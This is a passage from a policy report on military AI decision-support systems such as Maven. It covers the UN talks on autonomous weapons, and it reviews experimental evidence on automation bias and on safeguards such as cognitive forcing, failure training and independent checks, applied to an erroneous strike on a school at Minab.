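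Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and voluntary pledges. They agreed that more talks would be useful, but on little else. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States, which had just used Maven in a major war, did not attend.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

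The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon and has 128 member states. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2016. The UN General Assembly has encouraged this work, and its resolution *A/RES/80/57* asked the experts to complete a set of elements for an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states backed a further resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban.

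The experts adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that the law of war applies, and call for human judgement and control. They also cover risk reduction and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard.

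In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 members can block an agreement.

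Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might barely affect AI-DSS. A state could have an officer approve a new target every five seconds and argue that the treaty didn't apply. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a support system can in effect become an autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. A treaty would need to define human judgement carefully to prevent this.

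The drafts nevertheless contain ideas that would suit decision support. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) called for testing in realistic simulations and for training operators and their chain of command. Kahn and colleagues note that an earlier draft, from May 2025, called on states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The chair's public summary of the final elements mentions measures to reduce risk but not automation bias.

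### The same policy or a separate one?

Talks on military AI spread to more forums during 2025, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe. None of them is devoted to decision support. Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways in which states could deal with it:

- Add AI-DSS to the talks on autonomous weapons. States could use what they have learned there about human control and accountability. But those talks mostly avoid singling out AI, and decision-support software has many more uses than autonomous weapons do. The talks would have to ignore most of those uses or become too broad to go into detail.
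- Start a separate process, perhaps within REAIM, the General Assembly or the Geneva talks. It could look at automation bias, surveillance data and human rights in more depth. It would also need time, money and expertise, and might produce rules that conflict with those on autonomous weapons.
- Have no specific policy on AI-DSS, and rely on broader rules for military AI. This is flexible, but the rules would probably be too general to address the particular risks of decision support.

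Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between the systems could justify any of these options, and that the choice depends on what states are willing to support. They recommend that states consider a dedicated process, draw on the work on autonomous weapons, and fund research on what remains unclear.

A separate process for decision-support systems such as Maven currently seems like the better choice. The Geneva negotiators have two years to agree on autonomous weapons by consensus, and adding Maven to the agenda would give opponents another reason to block an accord. But negotiators in the two processes would need to stay in contact, because a single Patriot battery, for example, could fall under different rules in its manual and auto-fire modes. If the rules for manual mode were much weaker, a state could switch to it and have operators approve every shot without scrutiny.

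### The problem of secrecy

Rules on decision support would be hard to verify, because the behaviour that matters takes place inside classified headquarters. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but it can't show how long an officer spent on a target folder. Inspecting the software wouldn't help much either, because two headquarters could run identical copies of Maven while one spent an hour on each target and the other spent 30 seconds.

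An armed force may not be able to check its own compliance. US Central Command could not check it for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, because it did not know whether AI had played a part. Blanchard and Bruun write that using AI early in the targeting cycle can make it harder to trace how a later decision was made.

Secrecy is a serious obstacle to a treaty that depends on states catching one another's violations, but it is a weaker argument against having any rules. States can't watch an enemy's staff assess proportionality either, yet they have kept the proportionality rule, which investigators apply after an attack using whatever evidence they can get. Autonomous weapons are also difficult to inspect, since a software update could change which actions a drone takes without a person's approval.

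Requiring records of what the software recommended and what the reviewer examined would make later investigations easier. But a state could classify those records, so outsiders might still be unable to tell whether it had followed the rules.

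## Which safeguards reduce overreliance?

People follow wrong advice less often if they have to think about a case before accepting the software's recommendation. They also notice more of a system's omissions if it has failed during their training. Neither measure would reliably expose an outdated record like the one behind the Minab strike, but a check against a source outside the targeting database could. Most of the evidence comes from students, online volunteers, doctors and pilots. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these safeguards on serving targeting staff.

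### When the software gives wrong advice

A recommendation can change how even an expert sees the evidence. In a medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but it was a poor safeguard by itself. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 80 to 20 per cent and that of very experienced readers from 82 to 46 per cent.

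One remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 American adults recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the advice.

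| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so a quick one may work about as well as a slower one. In a headquarters with 1,000 target nominations, a 30-second wait for each would add about eight hours of staff time, while spending five minutes writing a first assessment of each would add about 83 hours.

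People also seem to have rejected more correct advice. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, so the gain on questions where the AI was wrong must have come with a loss on questions where it was right. The published averages imply that accuracy on the latter fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. In targeting, a similar loss would mean delaying or dropping strikes on some real military targets. That is probably acceptable if the target is a building that will still be there the next day, but less so if it is a missile launcher about to fire.

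Participants found the forced versions more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences weren't statistically significant. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an armed force shouldn't choose a design by asking users which they prefer. Too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

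Recording one's own judgement first has a further drawback. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which Cabitza and colleagues compared doctors who saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis with doctors who saw it afterwards. Seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall but made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who made their own diagnosis first tended to keep it if the AI disagreed, and to trust the AI too much later if it agreed.

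The method also requires evidence that people can assess for themselves, because an officer who sees only a database entry can't form an independent opinion of the building. An analyst could instead look at a recent image and write down what it shows before seeing how the database classifies the building.

### Why explanations often don't help

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom study each of an AI system's explanations, which should in theory let them spot bad reasoning, and may treat an explanation's mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. Vered, Livni and colleagues, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations saved time and often improved accuracy, but they did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it.

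Romeo and Conti also review an experiment in which software highlighted suspicious areas on mammograms. The highlighting improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it made them more likely to diagnose disease that wasn't there, probably because they focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. The yellow boxes that the Maven Smart System draws around vehicles could similarly lead an analyst to study the truck in the box and overlook the clinic beside it.

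Giving people reasons to doubt an AI's advice seems more useful than giving them reasons to accept it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which explanations of why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance, compared with ordinary explanations. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions made people more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Showing people the AI's past performance didn't have this benefit, and may have led them to rely on the AI more even when it was wrong.

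A target folder could therefore include the best evidence that the building is civilian, but somebody would have to look for that evidence. A language model writing the paragraph from the same old record might produce a few routine doubts and miss the important one.

### When the software misses something

Training can help people notice what a system has missed, provided the system fails during the training. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, and for half of them it failed to announce two of the ten faults in training.

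In the test that followed, the aid worked for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures. Each group had only about ten members, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large. Because the test came straight after the training, it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

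The training did not protect students against a different kind of error, wrong diagnoses. When the aid later gave one, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with little difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch more closely for faults that the aid had failed to announce. A course for Maven's users would therefore need to include both kinds of error, such as schools that the software had failed to flag and buses it had labelled as missile launchers.

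The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The spacecraft results are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 18 per cent of the better-trained group still missed the fault.

Training can also make people too suspicious of a system. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people made fewer errors when they encountered a system's weaknesses first, but underestimated what it could do. Instructors should therefore also let trainees see the system succeed, about as often as it does in actual use.

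CSET recommends that people who use decision-support systems in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role, and that units be certified regularly. An examination could include 50 wrong nominations among several hundred correct ones. If an officer caught 40 of the wrong ones, headquarters could estimate that officer's catch rate at 80 percent.

### When the data are old or conditions have changed

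A display that shows how confident a system is at each moment can help users recognize when to doubt it. In McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to change their response if the first one wasn't working.

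This depends on the accuracy of the confidence measure. The overconfident Air Force program, for example, would have misled its users. In the experiment with meals, telling people the AI's confidence brought no significant improvement over an explanation alone.

Overreliance also depends on whether a system describes the situation or tells people what to do. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared 27 pilots who had either no aid, a display that described the icing on their aircraft, or a display that gave commands. When the information was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one, especially if the aid gave commands. A targeting screen that displays "listed as a naval facility, last reviewed eight years ago" may therefore be safer than one that displays "recommended for attack".

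A military experiment suggests that warning people about old data is not enough to prevent mistakes. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 people play infantry soldiers in a simulation, using a hand-held display that showed the positions of friendly troops. When the positions were ten seconds out of date, participants shot significantly more friendly figures, whether or not they knew about the delay. Those who knew still couldn't see where each soldier had moved.

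An analyst with an eight-year-old target record is in a similar position. The analyst can tell from the date that the record may be wrong, but not what the building is now. Messages that only tell people to be careful also seem weak. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes a test in which people managing uncrewed vehicles were told to slow down and check the display if their trust was inappropriate. Romeo and Conti report that this feedback didn't help. Blocking old records until someone adds a recent image is more promising, though it would delay attacks on many targets whose records were still correct.

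### When reviewers have too little time

Limiting the number of target nominations per reviewer keeps the time for each target from shrinking as the software proposes more. No published experiment seems to have tested such a limit, but two findings support it indirectly. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that people complied with automation more when their mental workload was higher. A study by Cao and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, found that the AI's suggestions influenced people more when they had less time to decide, though people resisted that influence better on tasks such as spatial reasoning.

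In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) make a philosophical argument that supports the same conclusion. They treat good judgement as a finite resource, which suggests that commanders should ration it.

The obvious drawback is fewer targets, unless the headquarters adds reviewers, who may be hard to find. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely fill the jobs.

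The limit could vary with the target. CSET recommends that commanders decide, based on the risk, in which circumstances their staff may use a decision-support system. USAARL also found that people who used the automation more scored better on its test, so discouraging all use of the software would probably make their work worse.

### When everyone has the same wrong information

A second check can expose an outdated record only if it uses a different source, and whoever does it should preferably start without knowing the first answer. For example, one analyst might see the target folder while another identifies the building from a recent image alone. If one answers "barracks" and the other "school", someone must resolve the disagreement before the strike.

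People can look at the right evidence and still make the wrong decision. In the spacecraft experiment, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to disprove it. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for comparing the sources as well as looking at them.

Specialists in civilian harm could do this. The power to halt a strike would matter when commanders are in a hurry, as they reportedly were before Minab. No experiment seems to have tested such a power. A rough precedent is the Air Force's control over Patriot firing after 2003, which weakened the defence against ballistic missiles. Halting an attack on a fixed building usually carries less risk than restricting missile defence.

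How much protection the rule gave would depend on its details. If strikes go ahead unless a specialist objects, an understaffed team will let most of them through without review. Requiring a specialist's agreement for each strike on a building in a town would mean that a staff shortage delayed attacks instead.

### Learning from mistakes

Logging and assessment after a strike can keep a first mistake from being repeated. In the spacecraft experiment, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard a warning missed the first unannounced fault, but only 22 per cent missed the next. They presumably learned from the first because they saw the life-support system go wrong. An analyst who approves a bad target may see nothing go wrong unless someone assesses the strike and passes on the result. It might be worth quickly sending a provisional warning to everyone using the same database, even if investigators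 may later have to correct it.

CSET wants units to appoint responsible-AI officers who would document flaws in the software and mistakes by its users, much as the services already report accidents. A headquarters could also use logs of each reviewer's decisions to find reviewers who almost never reject the system's recommendations.

It is less clear that logging makes people more careful. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight-simulator experiment in which participants showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. But Romeo and Conti report that in the hiring study's own experiment, stressing participants' responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked. Telling them that the AI could make errors did lead them to check more.

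### Which measures could have caught the Minab record?

Some safeguards would have given staff a way to find the error in the school's record, while others would only have made them more cautious.

| Measure | Could it have caught the record before the strike? |
|---|---|
| Training with wrong advice | Perhaps, if it covered old records and staff had another source to check |
| Describing the image before seeing the label | Yes, if the analyst noticed the fence, entrances and play area |
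| A confidence score | Probably not, unless it reflected the record's age |
| The date of the record | Perhaps, but commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data |
| A block on old records | Yes, if someone examined a new image closely before lifting it |
| A second reviewer using the same database | No |
| A search of independent sources | Yes, since Iranian business listings included the school |
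| A limit on nominations | Only by leaving time for a better check |
| Civilian-harm staff able to halt the strike | Yes, if they looked beyond the outdated no-strike list |
| Logging and assessment afterwards | No, but they could have exposed similar records before later strikes |

Describing the image before seeing the label is less certain to have worked than the table may suggest. Staff reportedly looked at the site several times after 2019 without correcting the entry. They may have been trying to confirm that it was a naval facility, and an analyst who didn't know the label might have seen a school. But someone with 30 seconds and a poor image could still have written "walled compound, several buildings" and looked no further.

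The simplest fix would have been to pass along the 2019 note. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, and that Congress's audit agency pointed out long-standing problems with the system in 2020.

### Checking targets against public maps

Some experts propose having software flag conflicts between target records and public maps. This could catch errors like the one at Minab, provided that the map marked the school. The software could also check thousands of records in peacetime, when staff have time to investigate the conflicts.

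Reviewers may mistake the absence of a flag for evidence that a building is military. Both Skitka's students and those in the spacecraft experiment often missed problems that their aids did not flag. Romeo and Conti also cite a study by Matzen and colleagues in which people found it harder to detect an AI's misses than its false alarms.

As an illustration, suppose 10 of 1,000 nominated buildings are civilian, and reviewers catch five of them without the map check. Suppose also that reviewers act correctly on every flag.

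| Civilian buildings the map check flags | Missed if reviewers check the rest as before | Missed if reviewers stop checking the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 10 | 3 | 6 |

A good map check reduces mistakes even if reviewers become complacent, but a poor one leaves six mistakes instead of five if reviewers stop looking at the buildings it doesn't flag. Public maps may cover a small Iranian town badly, so a check that works well in one country could work poorly in another.

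False alarms also take up staff time. If the check wrongly flagged 100 military buildings, staff would spend about 17 hours clearing them at ten minutes each. An enemy could also cause false alarms deliberately by marking a barracks as a school on a public map. A flag should therefore lead to a human review rather than automatically remove the target.

The proposal is worth adopting if the software reports what it searched and what it found, instead of giving a verdict. "No school found in these two sources" is more accurate than a green tick. Before a war, an armed force could also test the check on 100 known schools in the region. If the check found only 60 of them, reviewers would know that an unflagged building could easily be a school.
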